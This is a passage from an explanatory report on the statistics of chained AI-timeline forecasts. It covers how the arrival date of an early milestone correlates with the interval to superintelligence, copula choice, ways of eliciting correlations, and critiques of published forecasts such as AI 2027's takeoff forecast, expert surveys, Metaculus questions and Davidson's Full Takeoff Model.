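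| T1 | D as drawn | T2 | D rearranged | T2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 2 years | 2030 | 2 years | 2030 |
| 2029 | 9 years | 2038 | 1 year | 2030 |
| 2031 | 3 years | 2034 | 5 years | 2036 |
| 2034 | 1 year | 2035 | 3 years | 2037 |
| 2040 | 5 years | 2045 | 9 years | 2049 |

The rank correlation rises from 0 to 0.8, but no value of T1 or D changes. Small samples can miss the target correlation. In a 20-draw example from *Working With Samples*, part of the documentation for the statistical software library aggregate, the target was 0.40 and the result was 0.26. Larger samples come much closer. When distributions are skewed, the ordinary and rank correlations can differ. Henke found that repeating the procedure brought the ordinary correlation closer to the target, but for highly skewed distributions it moved the rank correlation further away. A forecaster should therefore specify which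 of the two a figure refers to.

Copulas with the same rank correlation can differ greatly in the tails. The next table compares the normal copula with the Clayton copula, which links low values more tightly than high ones, and with a reversed Clayton copula, which does the opposite. All three have a rank correlation of 0.48.

| Copula | T1 in its earliest 10% and D in its shortest 10% | T1 in its latest 10% and D in its longest 10% |
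|---|---|---|
| Clayton | 5.3% | 1.8% |
| Normal | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| Reversed Clayton | 1.8% | 5.3% |
| Independence, for comparison | 1% | 1% |

The gap between the copulas widens at more extreme values. If the earlier milestone arrives by a date to which the forecaster gave only a 1% chance, the chance that D is in its shortest 1% is 50% under the Clayton copula, 13% under the normal one and 2% under the reversed Clayton. Werner and colleagues call this tail dependence. They criticise the common practice of using the normal copula without justification, as many financial modellers did before the 2008 crash.

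Davidson's reasoning about AI can help with the choice of copula. He argues that easy automation guarantees a small gap between the milestones, while the gap need not be large if automation is hard. Early arrival is then linked to short intervals more tightly than late arrival is to long ones, as in the Clayton copula. A forecaster who accepts this argument but uses the normal copula will underestimate the chance of a very early ASI.

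The main advantage of a copula is that the forecaster needs only one number beyond the two distributions. *Prior knowledge elicitation* (2021), a later review, describes the same separation between the individual distributions and the link between them for problems with many uncertain quantities. But the reasons for the link can't be seen from a single number, and few people know intuitively what a rank correlation of 0.4 means. *Rank order correlation and correlation matrices*, a guide from the risk analysis software maker Vose Software, recommends the method only where the correlation has little effect on the results, and suggests running the model with and without it to check. In a chained forecast, the correlation often has a large effect on the chance of an early T2. By that standard, arrival periods or scenarios are better for the main forecast, with a copula used to test how sensitive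 that forecast is to the correlation.

### Reweighting a joint simulation

In a joint simulation, each run produces T1 and T2 from the same sampled inputs, so the runs already include the dependence. If a forecaster accepts the simulated relation between T1 and D but disagrees about how likely the arrival dates are, they can keep the runs and reweight them, changing how much each one counts. Halstead has used reweighting in his own forecasts.

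Suppose arrival is early in 50% of the runs, middling in 30% and late in 20%, and the interval is under two years in 60% of the early runs, 40% of the middling runs and 20% of the late runs. Overall, 46% of the runs have a short interval. The forecaster gives the three periods chances of 30%, 40% and 30%, so each early run counts as 30/50 = 0.6 of a run, each middling run as 40/30 = 1.33 and each late run as 30/20 = 1.5. This weighting lowers the overall chance of a short interval to 40%, and the chance of early arrival with a short interval from 30% to 18%. These figures match those in the table of arrival periods, but the conditional chances now come from a model instead of the forecaster's own judgement.

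Reweighting takes little computation and preserves details of the simulation that nobody could specify by hand. It works well when the forecaster's probabilities are fairly close to the model's. With the weights above, 10,000 runs give about as much precision as 8,600 equally weighted runs. But if the forecaster gave 30% to a period containing only 1% of the runs, those 100 runs would determine nearly a third of the forecast. Reweighting also cannot add arrival dates that never occur in the simulation.

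It also assumes that the forecaster's reason for disagreeing about T1 has no further bearing on D. Two people might share a forecast for the AC that is later than a model's, one because they think today's AI is less capable than the model assumes, and the other because they think chips will be scarce for decades. Reweighting by arrival date gives both the same distribution for T2, although scarce chips are a much stronger reason to expect a long interval. If the simulation records its inputs, reweighting the runs by the disputed input is better.

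### Asking people for a correlation

All these methods except reweighting depend on someone's judgement of how T1 and D are related. To test how well people judge such relationships, Clemen and Reilly calculated the true correlations for three pairs of financial returns from 20 years of data, then asked 58 business students about the pairs.

| Pair | True correlation | Average direct estimate | Average error of the direct estimates |
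|---|---|---|---|
| Two stock market indices | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| Chrysler shares and a car industry index | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.22 |
| Chrysler and Eli Lilly shares | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.32 |

The students also answered two kinds of indirect question, and Clemen and Reilly converted the answers into correlations. All three methods had an average error of about 0.25. The students ranked the pairs correctly on average, but underestimated the two strong correlations.

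One of the indirect questions works well for AI milestones: "Suppose the AC arrives at your 10th percentile date. At what percentile of your interval distribution would you then expect D to fall?" The rank correlation is the answer's distance from 50 divided by the given percentile's distance from 50. An answer of 30 gives 20/40 = 0.5. An answer of 5 would be a mistake, since it implies a correlation above 1.

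The other indirect question is harder to adapt. Given two random cases, how likely is it that the one with the higher value of one quantity also has the higher value of the other? This is easy to picture for the heights and weights of two men. Clemen and Reilly warn that the question may be less useful for one-time events such as global warming, and the arrival of an AC is also one.

*Assessing dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000) reports two experiments comparing six ways to ask people how strongly two quantities are related. Asking directly for a correlation gave the most accurate answers and no mathematically impossible ones, and people found it easier than the other methods. Training helped, and so did averaging one person's answers from several methods. Winkler and Clemen (2004) found that averaging over several experts also improves accuracy, though each added expert helps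 less.

Werner and colleagues report more mixed evidence on direct estimates of dependence. Several earlier researchers had judged such estimates unreliable, and one study concluded that even trained statisticians find them difficult to make from a scatterplot. Werner and colleagues attribute the good results in other studies mainly to participants knowing enough statistics. In experiments by Clemen and colleagues, questions about conditional probabilities ranked fourth of six for accuracy and among the worst for consistency, while questions about the chance of two things happening together were the least accurate. Estimating intervals by arrival period may have similar problems, because those estimates are conditional probabilities. People who are good at estimating single quantities may also not be good at judging dependence. In a rainfall study described in the review, the experts who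 scored best on one did not score best on the other.

Most of these experiments used students and familiar quantities with known answers. Errors are probably larger for AI milestones, which nobody has observed. Even an average error of 0.25 is considerable. If the estimated correlation is 0.25 and the true one could be anywhere from 0 to 0.5, the standard deviation of T2 in the example with 5 and 2 years could be from 5.4 to 6.2 years.

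Clemen and Reilly checked how much errors of this size matter in a model of a small airline's profit. They shifted four correlations up or down by 0.25 in every combination that was mathematically possible. In half of the 76 cases, the standard deviation of profit stayed within 13% of the original. Treating all the inputs as independent raised the standard deviation by 17%. In that model, roughly estimating the correlations usually distorted the standard deviation less than ignoring them did.

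A sensible compromise is to ask the forecaster for the correlation directly, then check it by asking how likely D is to be shorter than its median if T1 comes before its median. Under a normal copula, a probability of 50% corresponds to no correlation, 60% to a correlation of about 0.3, 67% to 0.5 and 80% to about 0.8. If the two answers disagree badly, the forecaster hasn't yet worked out how T1 and D are related.

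### Default correlations in cost and schedule risk

Analysts who estimate the cost or duration of large projects often face this problem, and many use standard correlation values, the best known being Book's 0.2. Besides the two scoring rules that gave 25% and 63%, Smart tried minimising the error in the total standard deviation, which gave 50% regardless of the number of parts.

That result follows because the total standard deviation always rises with the correlation. The guess with the smallest average error is therefore the middle of the range of correlations considered possible. Smart considered everything from 0 to 1, because he expected the costs of a system's parts to rise together on average. For AI milestones, even the sign of the correlation is disputed. If every value from −1 to 1 were equally likely, the same rule would give a default of zero. The defaults therefore mostly reflect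 the assumed range, and a forecaster who uses one also accepts that assumption.

Smart also points out that when one cost is calculated from another, nobody needs to choose a correlation, because the calculation links them. The same is true of scenarios and joint simulations.

In schedule risk, some analysts use high correlations to get the widest plausible result. Vose Software says this helps offset overconfidence and accounts for influences on the whole project, such as its managers' competence, but it considers high correlations unjustified without a logical reason or evidence. Iskandar (2026), in *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models*, argues by contrast that analysts should assume independence only when they can defend it. For AI milestones, there are specific reasons to expect a positive correlation and others to expect a negative one, so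 a correlation of zero needs an argument as much as any other value.

Werner and colleagues describe a different kind of default, used by engineers who study human error. These engineers classify the dependence between two errors in words, and each level has a formula for how much the first error raises the chance of the second. If the second error normally has probability p, its probability after the first is (1 + Kp)/(K + 1), where K is 19 for low dependence, 6 for medium and 1 for high. Suppose a very early T1 and a very short D each have a 10% chance. After a very early T1, the chance of a very short D is 14.5% with low dependence, 23% with medium and 55% with high. The values of K come from another field, so there is no special reason to trust them here, but the scale lets a forecaster describe the early tail directly without choosing a copula.

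Another technique from project scheduling starts with a shared cause. The analyst asks an expert for the range of an activity's duration, then asks how wide that range would be on average if the expert knew the state of a common risk factor, such as the weather. If the range shrinks from ten days to five, the factor explains 50% of the uncertainty. A forecaster could ask the same questions about D and then T1, using the computing power that AGI requires as the common factor. If knowing this requirement would hardly narrow D, the requirement can't create a strong link between D and T1, however much it affects the arrival date.

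### What to report

A chained forecast should give its result at several correlations between T1 and D, including a negative one. The next table uses normal distributions for both, with a mean of 12 years and a standard deviation of 5 years for T1, and a mean of 5 years and a standard deviation of 2 years for D.

| Correlation between T1 and D | Chance that T2 comes within 7 years | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
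|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 1.9% | 10.9 years | 17 years | 23.1 years |
| 0 | 3.2% | 10.1 years | 17 years | 23.9 years |
| 0.3 | 4.5% | 9.4 years | 17 years | 24.6 years |
| 0.6 | 5.9% | 8.8 years | 17 years | 25.2 years |

The median stays the same, but the 10th and 90th percentiles each move by about two years, and the chance of arrival within seven years triples. Forecasters should therefore report the early percentiles and the chance of arrival by whatever date matters for the decision.

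Iskandar found a similar pattern in a model of losses from a disease outbreak, using eleven assumptions about dependence. The lowest possible median loss was about $0.31 million in every case, while the highest ranged from $2.86 million to $3.08 million. The highest possible chance of losing more than $3 million ranged from 46% to 53%. Most of the uncertainty came from the inputs themselves, but changing the dependence assumption almost entirely affected the upper bounds on losses.

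The forecast should also state the conditions on both estimates, the chance that T2 never arrives, the type of correlation and the copula. The choice of copula can matter as much as the correlation, and as the limits for unknown dependence showed, varying only the correlation doesn't cover all the possible effects of dependence. If a decision would be the same in every row of such a table and under a copula with stronger dependence in the early tail, the forecaster can stop there. If it would change, estimating separate intervals for early and late arrival is more useful than choosing between correlations of 0.3 and 0.4.

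## Published forecasts that use a separately estimated interval

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the April 2025 scenario AI 2027, gives the most detailed published estimate of an interval. It divides the time from a superhuman coder (SC) to ASI into three gaps. Other forecasters have asked AI researchers or the public directly for an interval. A reader can't simply add any of these estimates to an arrival forecast, and the reason differs from case to case.

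### From a superhuman coder to ASI

Kokotajlo and Lifland place two milestones between the SC and ASI. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) does the job of the best human AI researcher, but 30 times faster and in many copies. A superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) is better than the leading company's best researcher by twice the gap between that person and the company's median researcher.

For each gap, they estimated how long human researchers would need to cross it without the new AI or more computing power, then divided that time by the factor by which AI speeds up software research. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), Lifland explained that the division is legitimate because the factor compares people with and without AI at the same stage, when the remaining problems are equally hard.

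| Gap | Years for humans alone (80% range) | Speed-up at the start and end of the gap | Calendar time (80% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR | 15% chance of 0, otherwise 4 (1.5 to 10) | 5 and 25 | 0.3 years (0 to 0.95) |
| SAR to SIAR | 19 (2.3 to 380) | 25 and 250 | 0.3 years (0.04 to about 6) |
| SIAR to ASI | 95 (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 and 2,000 | 0.16 years (0.01 to over 100) |

The speed-up grows during each gap. If it grows by the same factor with every equal share of the gap, from a at the start to b at the end, H years of human work take

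H × (1/a − 1/b) / ln(b/a)

calendar years. This amounts to dividing by about 10 for the SC to SAR, 64 for the SAR to SIAR and 590 for the SIAR to ASI, which reproduces the published medians. It also exposes a probable misprint. The forecast gives 56 years as the upper end for the SAR to SIAR, but 380 years divided by 64 is about 6, and that fits the forecast's own table of dates.

If the SC arrives in March 2027, the median dates are July 2027 for the SAR, November 2027 for the SIAR and April 2028 for ASI. The 80% range for ASI runs from June 2027 to after 2100. The medians of the three individual gaps add up to nine months, but the median for the whole interval from the SC to ASI is about thirteen. The 10th percentiles of the gaps add up to less than three weeks, while the 10th percentile for the whole interval is three months.

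Lifland calls the human-only times the biggest weakness of the method, because it is hard to know how to ask anyone about them. The estimate of the time from SC to SAR combines four possibilities. The first, with a 15% chance, is that the first SC is already an SAR or very close to one. The second, with a 25% chance, is that it lacks some skills but that training them needs no more computing power than the SC did, which would take people about two years. The third, with a 30% chance, is that training those skills needs more computing power, and the fourth, also with a 30% chance, is that there is an obstacle that requires new science. The estimate for each of the last two cases is about five years. These are judgements about work nobody has attempted, and according to a disclaimer from December 2025, the forecast relies heavily on intuition.

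### How dependence between the gaps adds up

Suppose an interval consists of n gaps, each with standard deviation s, and every pair of gaps has the same correlation r. The variance of the total contains n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of r·s², counting each pair in both orders. The standard deviation of the total is therefore

s × √(n + n(n − 1)r).

| Number of gaps | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 |
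|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4s | 1.5s | 1.7s | 2s |
| 3 | 1.7s | 2.0s | 2.4s | 3s |
| 5 | 2.2s | 3.0s | 3.9s | 5s |
| 10 | 3.2s | 5.3s | 7.4s | 10s |

For three gaps, a correlation of 0.5 between each pair makes the interval about 40% more uncertain than it would be if they were independent. Correlations between the gaps and the arrival date, T1, also accumulate. If T1 has a correlation of 0.2 with each of three independent gaps, its correlation with the whole interval is 0.2 × √3, or 0.35. A forecaster who examines the gaps one at a time could dismiss each correlation as negligible and miss the moderate correlation between T1 and the whole interval.

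In AI 2027's takeoff forecast, the gaps are not independent. The method relies on a quantity that can be called A, the number of years that people would need to get from an AI as good as the company's median researcher to an SAR. Kokotajlo and Lifland put A at 5 years, with an 80% range of 1 to 25, and gave it a correlation of 0.8 with the human-only time from the SC to the SAR. The human-only time from the SAR to the SIAR then follows from A:

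(10 + A) × ((10 + A)/10)² − (10 + A).

The 10 is the amount of research completed before the median-level AI exists, measured in years of work at the 2025 scale. The formula assumes diminishing returns, so each equal improvement in AI requires the same proportional increase in total research. Going from the SAR to the SIAR takes twice as many doublings of that total as going from the median-level AI to the SAR. A similar formula gives the time from the SIAR to ASI, using the SAR-to-SIAR time and one new random draw for the size of the last jump.

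Here are the results for four values of A, with the last jump at its median size:

| A | SAR to SIAR, humans alone | SAR to SIAR, with AI | SIAR to ASI, humans alone | SIAR to ASI, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.3 years | 2 weeks | 4.4 years | 3 days |
| 5 years | 19 years | 3.5 months | 80 years | 7 weeks |
| 10 years | 60 years | 11 months | 560 years | 11 months |
| 25 years | 390 years | 6 years | 18,000 years | 30 years |

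Doubling A from 5 to 10 years triples the SAR-to-SIAR gap and multiplies the SIAR-to-ASI gap by seven. The three gaps in a run are therefore usually all short or all long. Drawing independently from the three published ranges would lose this correlation and produce too few runs in which all three gaps are short.

The square-root formula can't measure how much spread the link adds here, because the gaps are unequal. The last gap also has such a heavy tail that only percentiles of the simulated total are a sensible measure of spread.

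The speed-ups are another common cause, but Kokotajlo and Lifland used fixed values for them and list this as a limitation. Their evidence was much less certain. Two methods gave the SAR a speed-up of 26 and 24, with 90% ranges of 8 to 139 and 5 to 112. A third gave 417, which they considered too high. They multiplied the SAR's speed-up by ten to get the SIAR's, then multiplied that by eight to get ASI's. If the SAR's true speed-up were 8 instead of 25, both later gaps would take three times as long, and the gap before them would take 60% longer.

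Four professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch also estimated parts of the chain. For the step from the SAR to the SIAR, three of them gave a median of 11.5 human-only years and one calendar year, while Kokotajlo and Lifland gave 19 years and 0.3 years. The FutureSearch group expected less work to remain but expected it to take longer, which implies they expected AI to help much less. Their upper estimate for the human-only time was 27 years, compared with Kokotajlo and Lifland's 380. With so few forecasters, the comparison can't show which group is right, but it does show a disagreement about how much AI would help, which the fixed speed-ups leave out.

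### Everything depends on March 2027

The takeoff forecast assumes that the SC arrives in March 2027, to match the scenario. Its April 2028 date for ASI is therefore March 2027 plus the estimated interval from SC to ASI, and doesn't account for uncertainty about when the SC will arrive.

The companion timelines forecast from the AI Futures Project included three overall forecasts for the SC, with medians of 2028, 2030 and 2033. The narrowest of their 80% ranges ran from 2026 to 2040, and the other two extended beyond 2050. Lifland's median was 2030. ASI can't come before the SC in this chain, so his chance of ASI by April 2028 had to be below 50%, even though April 2028 was the median in the takeoff forecast he co-wrote. The two documents are consistent, but quoting only the takeoff forecast badly overstates how soon its authors expected ASI.

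A fixed date also hides how the speed of AI progress affects both the milestone and the interval after it. The AI Futures Project later judged that AI was progressing about 70–90% as fast as AI 2027 had predicted. The scenario came out in April 2025, 23 months before its SC and 36 months before the forecast's median date for ASI. If one constant speed in that range applied to the whole period, the SC would arrive between May 2027 and January 2028, and ASI between August 2028 and July 2029. The range is about seven months wide for the SC and eleven for ASI. Adding a fixed thirteen months to the SC's date would make the ASI range only seven months wide.

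The assumption of constant computing power matters most in runs with long intervals. It is reasonable over a few months, when companies can't build many data centres, but very unlikely to hold over decades. The upper end of the range for ASI, after 2100, comes from runs that last decades. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought their 90th percentile of a million human-only years was probably too high, though they noted that progress on a fixed set of chips might conceivably slow down that much. The upper end therefore describes a world in which AI research stalls and nobody adds chips, so it shouldn't go into a forecast of when ASI will arrive.

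Kokotajlo and Lifland give one reason why the thirteen-month interval may not apply to an SC that arrives in a year other than 2027. They think most barriers that could prevent an SAR in 2027 would also prevent an SC in 2027. An SC that arrives that early is therefore evidence that few such barriers exist, which makes a short gap to the SAR more likely.

A late SC would not necessarily be followed by a long interval. A barrier that researchers overcome in order to build the SC delays T1 and leaves D unchanged, as does a chip shortage that ends before the earlier milestone. A barrier that persisted after the SC would lengthen D. This could happen if engineers found a way to build a coder without solving the underlying problem.

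Diminishing returns link the length of the interval more clearly to the SC's arrival date. The formulas for the later gaps start from ten years of accumulated research. Suppose an SC arrives only after twice as much research, and each further step still needs the same proportional increase. The time humans alone would need to get from SAR to SIAR, and from SIAR to ASI, would then double. A larger research workforce or more computing power by that date would offset some of this. A forecaster using the AI 2027 interval for a later SC should therefore re-estimate these inputs for the later date instead of shifting the published distribution to a later start.

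The group has since replaced this method: AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts both dates in one simulation.

### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* asked people who don't forecast for a living about intervals that start at high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). HLMI exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The survey asked respondents to assume that HLMI will exist at some point, then to give the chance of two developments within two years and within thirty years after HLMI.

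| Development after HLMI | Responses | Median chance within 2 years | Median chance within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global technological improvement speeds up dramatically, for example tenfold | 298 | 20% | 80% |
| Machines are vastly better than humans at all professions | 282 | 10% | 60% |

The second question describes a weaker milestone than ASI. It includes machines that are "vastly cheaper" as well as those that are vastly more capable, so a large fall in running costs might be enough to meet it.

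Two probabilities don't determine a distribution for D. A lognormal distribution fitted to the 10% and 60% figures has a median of 19 years and a 90th percentile of 184 years. A Weibull distribution, another common choice for waiting times, fits them too, with a median of 21 years but a 90th percentile of only 95 years. The survey can therefore support a median of roughly twenty years, but not a reliable upper end. Treating the two figures as one person's view is also an approximation, because each is the median of a different set of answers.

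Twenty years is much longer than AI 2027's thirteen months. The difference in milestones doesn't obviously explain the gap, since HLMI is in most respects a much later starting point than an AI that is superhuman only at coding. The form of the question may explain part of it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that people predict later dates when asked for the chance of a milestone by a given year than when asked for the year that corresponds to a given chance. For HLMI, asking for the chance gave a median of 34 years, and asking for the year gave a median of 17. Nobody knows which form is more accurate. The published HLMI forecast, with a median of 2047, gives both forms equal weight, but the interval questions asked only for the chance, so adding the two estimates combines answers with different biases.

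The choice of starting point matters even more. The same survey asked other respondents when machines would be able to do all occupations, a milestone that sounds almost the same as HLMI. Their median answer was 2116, which is 69 years later than the median for HLMI. That gap is more than three times the median interval.

Matching answers by respondent looks possible for some participants, because AI Impacts published the anonymised responses. Each participant received only one of three questions about rapid progress after HLMI, and only 1,714 of the 2,778 answered the question about HLMI's date. If the survey assigned the questions independently, about 170 people gave both a date for HLMI and an interval to vastly superhuman machines.

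Those pairs would show whether people who expect HLMI early also expect a short interval. In a forecast that pools all respondents, this is the part of the covariance that comes from differences between people. The other part comes from how each person thinks the interval depends on when HLMI arrives. The survey can't measure that part because "at some point" doesn't give respondents a date. A better question would ask for the interval twice, once assuming HLMI in 2030 and once assuming HLMI in 2060.

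*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) describes an older survey that used nearly the same question and has the same limitation. The median estimate of the chance of superintelligence was 10% within two years of HLMI and 75% within thirty. The means were 19% and 62%, with standard deviations of 24 and 35 percentage points, so respondents disagreed widely. The median for thirty years was 90% in the AGI group and 50% in the TOP100 group. Combining one group's interval with another group's arrival date would produce a forecast that neither group gave.

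### A forecasting platform

In *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, casens (2021), a user of the forecasting platform Metaculus, asked how much time would pass between the first weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI. In late October 2025, the combined estimate of 332 forecasters was 32.6 months. The median forecast on a separate question, about when the first weakly general AI would appear, was 27 September 2027.

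The median for T2 should be later than June 2030, the date given by adding the two medians, because both distributions have long tails. For the first milestone's arrival date, the quartiles, which enclose the middle half of the probability, were April 2026 and May 2031. For the interval, a Metaculus snapshot with 320 forecasters gave a median of 29.9 months and quartiles of 8 months and 10 years. If both distributions are roughly lognormal and independent, the median for superintelligence is around 2033.

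Forecasters gave a 12% chance that the interval exceeds 50 years, the last value that the platform records. The 90th percentile is therefore above 50 years, and the interval has no published 80% range. A lognormal distribution with the same quartiles has a shorter late tail, with about a 7% chance of exceeding 50 years.

The two questions also define the arrival of weak AGI differently. The interval starts when someone creates one, but the date question resolves only when someone has devised, tested and publicly announced one. Adding the estimates therefore counts any delay between creation and announcement twice. The forecasters also differ, since about 1,700 people answered the date question but only 332 answered the interval question. Metaculus displays each question's combined distribution, which doesn't show how one person's two answers relate. A similar interval question with a different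 end point, a superintelligent "oracle", had a different group of 240 forecasters and a shorter median of 22.4 months, with quartiles of 5 months and 13 years.

### Reading an interval off two dates

In newer panels, the same people have forecast more than one date. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a spring 2026 survey wave in which AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an excellent forecasting record) gave timelines for AGI and for a scenario of rapid AI progress. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* covers an earlier wave about the mechanism, including whether AI that improves AI would lead to an explosion of capabilities.

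A panel of this kind can match one person's answers across questions, which is an advantage over Metaculus. But the questions are about dates, so a reader who wants an interval has to subtract one date from the other. The result is misleading even when both dates come from one careful person.

In the AXRP interview, Lifland put his median for the AC at about 2032 and for an AI that outperforms top experts at about 2035. These medians are three years apart, but his median for the time between the milestones was only about 1.25 years. He attributed the difference to adding two distributions with long tails. His median for superintelligence was probably 2036, four years after his AC median, but his median for that interval was two years. Subtracting the milestone medians would give roughly twice his median for each interval.

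Lifland also put the 80th percentile of the interval from the AC to superintelligence at ten years or a bit more. This makes a chained forecast much better grounded than the two-year estimate alone would, but he didn't say in the interview how the interval would change if the AC came early or late. A reader who samples the interval independently of the AC's date adds their own assumption.

Other forecasts give a single number for the interval. *Superintelligence*, an index page for the blog Astral Codex Ten, quotes a post that puts superintelligence "41 months after" an earlier milestone.

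### An arrival forecast with no interval

METR's simpler model has the opposite gap. It stops at 99% automation of AI research, so the reader has to supply D, although the model already contains some of the information needed to do so.

The model has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. Each simulated history draws its parameters independently of one another and keeps them fixed throughout. The most relevant parameter is v, which controls how quickly better AI leads to more automation. The automated share of research, f, follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. To get from 50% to a higher share f, effective compute has to grow by a factor of (f/(1 − f))^(1/v).

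| 1/v | Growth needed from 50% to 90% automation | Growth needed from 90% to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (fast end of the range) | 27-fold | 36-fold |
| 4.2 (slow end of the range) | about 10,000-fold | about 24,000-fold |

The model's parameters are independent, but the dates they produce for 90% and 99% automation are correlated. If automation is slow, 90% arrives late and the step from there to 99% is also long. The link is stronger because the model's inputs grow more slowly after 2029. Computing power grows 2.6-fold a year until then and more slowly afterwards, while human research labour doubles every year until then and grows by 10% a year afterwards. If 90% arrives late, inputs therefore grow more slowly during the step to 99%.

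A ministry that takes METR's distribution and adds "about two years" for the step to ASI ignores this link after 99% automation. Slow automation would probably still lengthen the interval beyond that point, though not necessarily by as much. METR notes that takeoff could be faster than it predicts if AI becomes far better than people at choosing experiments. It would be better to keep the simulated histories, with their values of v, and give the slow ones a longer interval, though how much longer would still be a judgement.

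### What the reader has to supply

The cases differ in what they leave out, and so in what it takes to turn them into a forecast of T2:

| Omission | Example | What the reader has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| The spread of D | The 41-month interval | A full distribution for D |
| The spread of T1 | Kokotajlo and Lifland's SC in March 2027 | A distribution for the SC's date, and intervals for other dates |
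| How D varies with T1 | AI Impacts, Metaculus and Lifland's interview | A link between the two estimates, and a check that the milestones match |
| D itself | METR | An interval that starts at 99% automation |

None of these sources draws T1 and D independently. A reader who convolves an arrival date from one question with an interval from another adds the assumption that the two are independent.

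Leaving out the spread of T1 usually understates the uncertainty in T2 more than leaving out the spread of D. In the example with standard deviations of 5 years for T1 and 2 years for D, T2 has a standard deviation of 5.4 years if T1 and D are independent. Using a single value for D lowers this to 5 years, while using a fixed date for T1 lowers it to 2. Anyone who reads a forecast with a fixed arrival date as a forecast of T2 therefore sees less than half of the uncertainty.

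## Published models that simulate both dates together

Each run of a joint simulation draws one set of inputs, such as how much computing power full automation needs and how quickly research gets harder, and then simulates AI progress in small time steps. Thousands of runs show how long D tends to be when T1 is early or late, so nobody has to choose a correlation between them.

The modeller still makes judgements about dependence, but does so by judging what drives AI progress. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023) and the AI Futures Model (first published in December 2025) are two detailed public models that work this way.

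### The Full Takeoff Model

Davidson's model simulates the world economy along with AI research. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* describes three production functions, for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each one turns capital, labour and effective compute into output, which determines how much capital, computing power and automation is available in the next step. According to the *Takeoff speeds report*, AI takes over a task once someone has done a training run large enough for AI to learn it and there is enough computing power to replace every human doing it. Automation speeds up research, and better hardware and software then allow larger training runs.

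The code for the simulation, Epoch AI's *Full Takeoff Model*, builds a distribution for each input from three guesses. The aggressive value, best guess and conservative value serve as the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. The main results summarise 10,000 draws, according to Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*.

Some dependence enters before the simulation starts. Users can set rank correlations between groups of inputs in a spreadsheet, and can test their effect by setting them to zero and rerunning the model. Some combinations of inputs are also impossible, such as a low requirement for full automation with a large gap between 20% and 100% automation. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023), the project's summary, reports that ruling these out lowers the median gap from 10,000-fold to about 2,000-fold and shortens the typical takeoff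 from about five years to four.

The rest of the dependence arises during the runs, mainly because takeoff both starts earlier and goes faster when AI is easier to develop. The *Takeoff speeds report* gives an idea of how strong this effect is. It counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles within a single year. Takeoff was slow in 74% of runs when the median requirement for full automation was 10³⁶ FLOP, but in only 49% when the median was 10³¹.

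Published headline figures for the model differ. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median date of 2045 for AGI and a median takeoff of 3.6 years, provided AGI arrives before 2100. Davidson gives 2043 and about 3 years. Leaving out runs in which AGI arrives after 2100 makes the median earlier, so the condition can't explain why 2045 is later than 2043. The figures probably come from different versions of the inputs.

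### Testing the results for independence

The published results include percentiles for the date of 20% automation (T1), the date of 100% automation (T2) and the interval between them (D). Readers can use these to check whether T1 and D behave as if they were independent, by drawing each independently from its published distribution, adding the draws, and comparing the distribution of the sums with the model's distribution for T2.

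| | 10th percentile | 20th percentile | Median | 80th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 in the model | 2027.7 | 2030.0 | 2038.3 | 2058.8 |
| D in the model | 0.8 years | 1.2 years | 2.9 years | 7.6 years |
| T2 in the model | 2029.6 | 2032.7 | 2043.3 | 2070.3 |
| T2 if T1 and D were independent | about 2031 | about 2034 | about 2044 | about 2066 |
| T2 under perfect positive dependence | about 2029 | about 2031 | about 2042 | about 2071 |

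Assuming that the interval is independent of T1 gives too narrow a range. The 20th and 80th percentiles of T1 are 29 years apart. Adding an independent interval would widen this range to about 32 years, but in the model it is almost 38, so the interval adds roughly three times as much width as it would under independence. Perfect positive dependence would give about 40 years, so T1 and the interval are strongly linked in the model.

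The early end of the forecast matters most to someone who has to prepare. In the model, full automation has a 10% chance of arriving by the summer of 2029. If the milestone date and the interval were independent, the chance would be between 6% and 7%.

The check has several weaknesses:

- It relies on a handful of percentiles, and the values between them are estimates. The calculated dates could be off by half a year or so, which is less than the differences at the 10th, 20th and 80th percentiles.
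- The percentiles for D leave out the 11% of runs in which full automation doesn't arrive before 2100, but those for T1 and T2 include them. This is unlikely to rescue independence. If T1 and D were independent, most runs would finish by 2100 even with a long interval, so the omission would hardly change the distribution of D. It does make the exact strength of the link uncertain.
- The 90th percentile of T2 is 2100 or later, so the check can't cover the late tail.
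- The percentiles can't show which mechanism links T1 and D, or how much of the link comes from rank correlations that someone set by hand. That would take the individual runs, or new runs with different settings.

As with Lifland's dates, subtracting one median from the other would overstate the typical interval. The median dates for 20% and 100% automation are 5 years apart, but the median interval is 2.9 years.

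For his final estimate, Davidson adjusted the simulated interval by eye to account for sudden jumps in capability and for delays in training and deploying AI, neither of which the model covers well. His 80% range widened from 0.8 to 12.5 years in the simulation to 0.3 to 20 years, while the median stayed at about 3. These percentiles describe D on its own, so anyone who combines them with the simulated dates for 20% automation has to decide whether the extra fast takeoffs belong with early arrivals, late arrivals or both.

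### How newer data moved both dates

With Davidson's best guesses, the model originally predicted full automation in about 2040. Later estimates from Epoch AI implied that the effective compute used in the largest training runs was growing about 12-fold a year, compared with about 2.5-fold in the original model. Using the faster growth rate moves the predicted date to late 2034.

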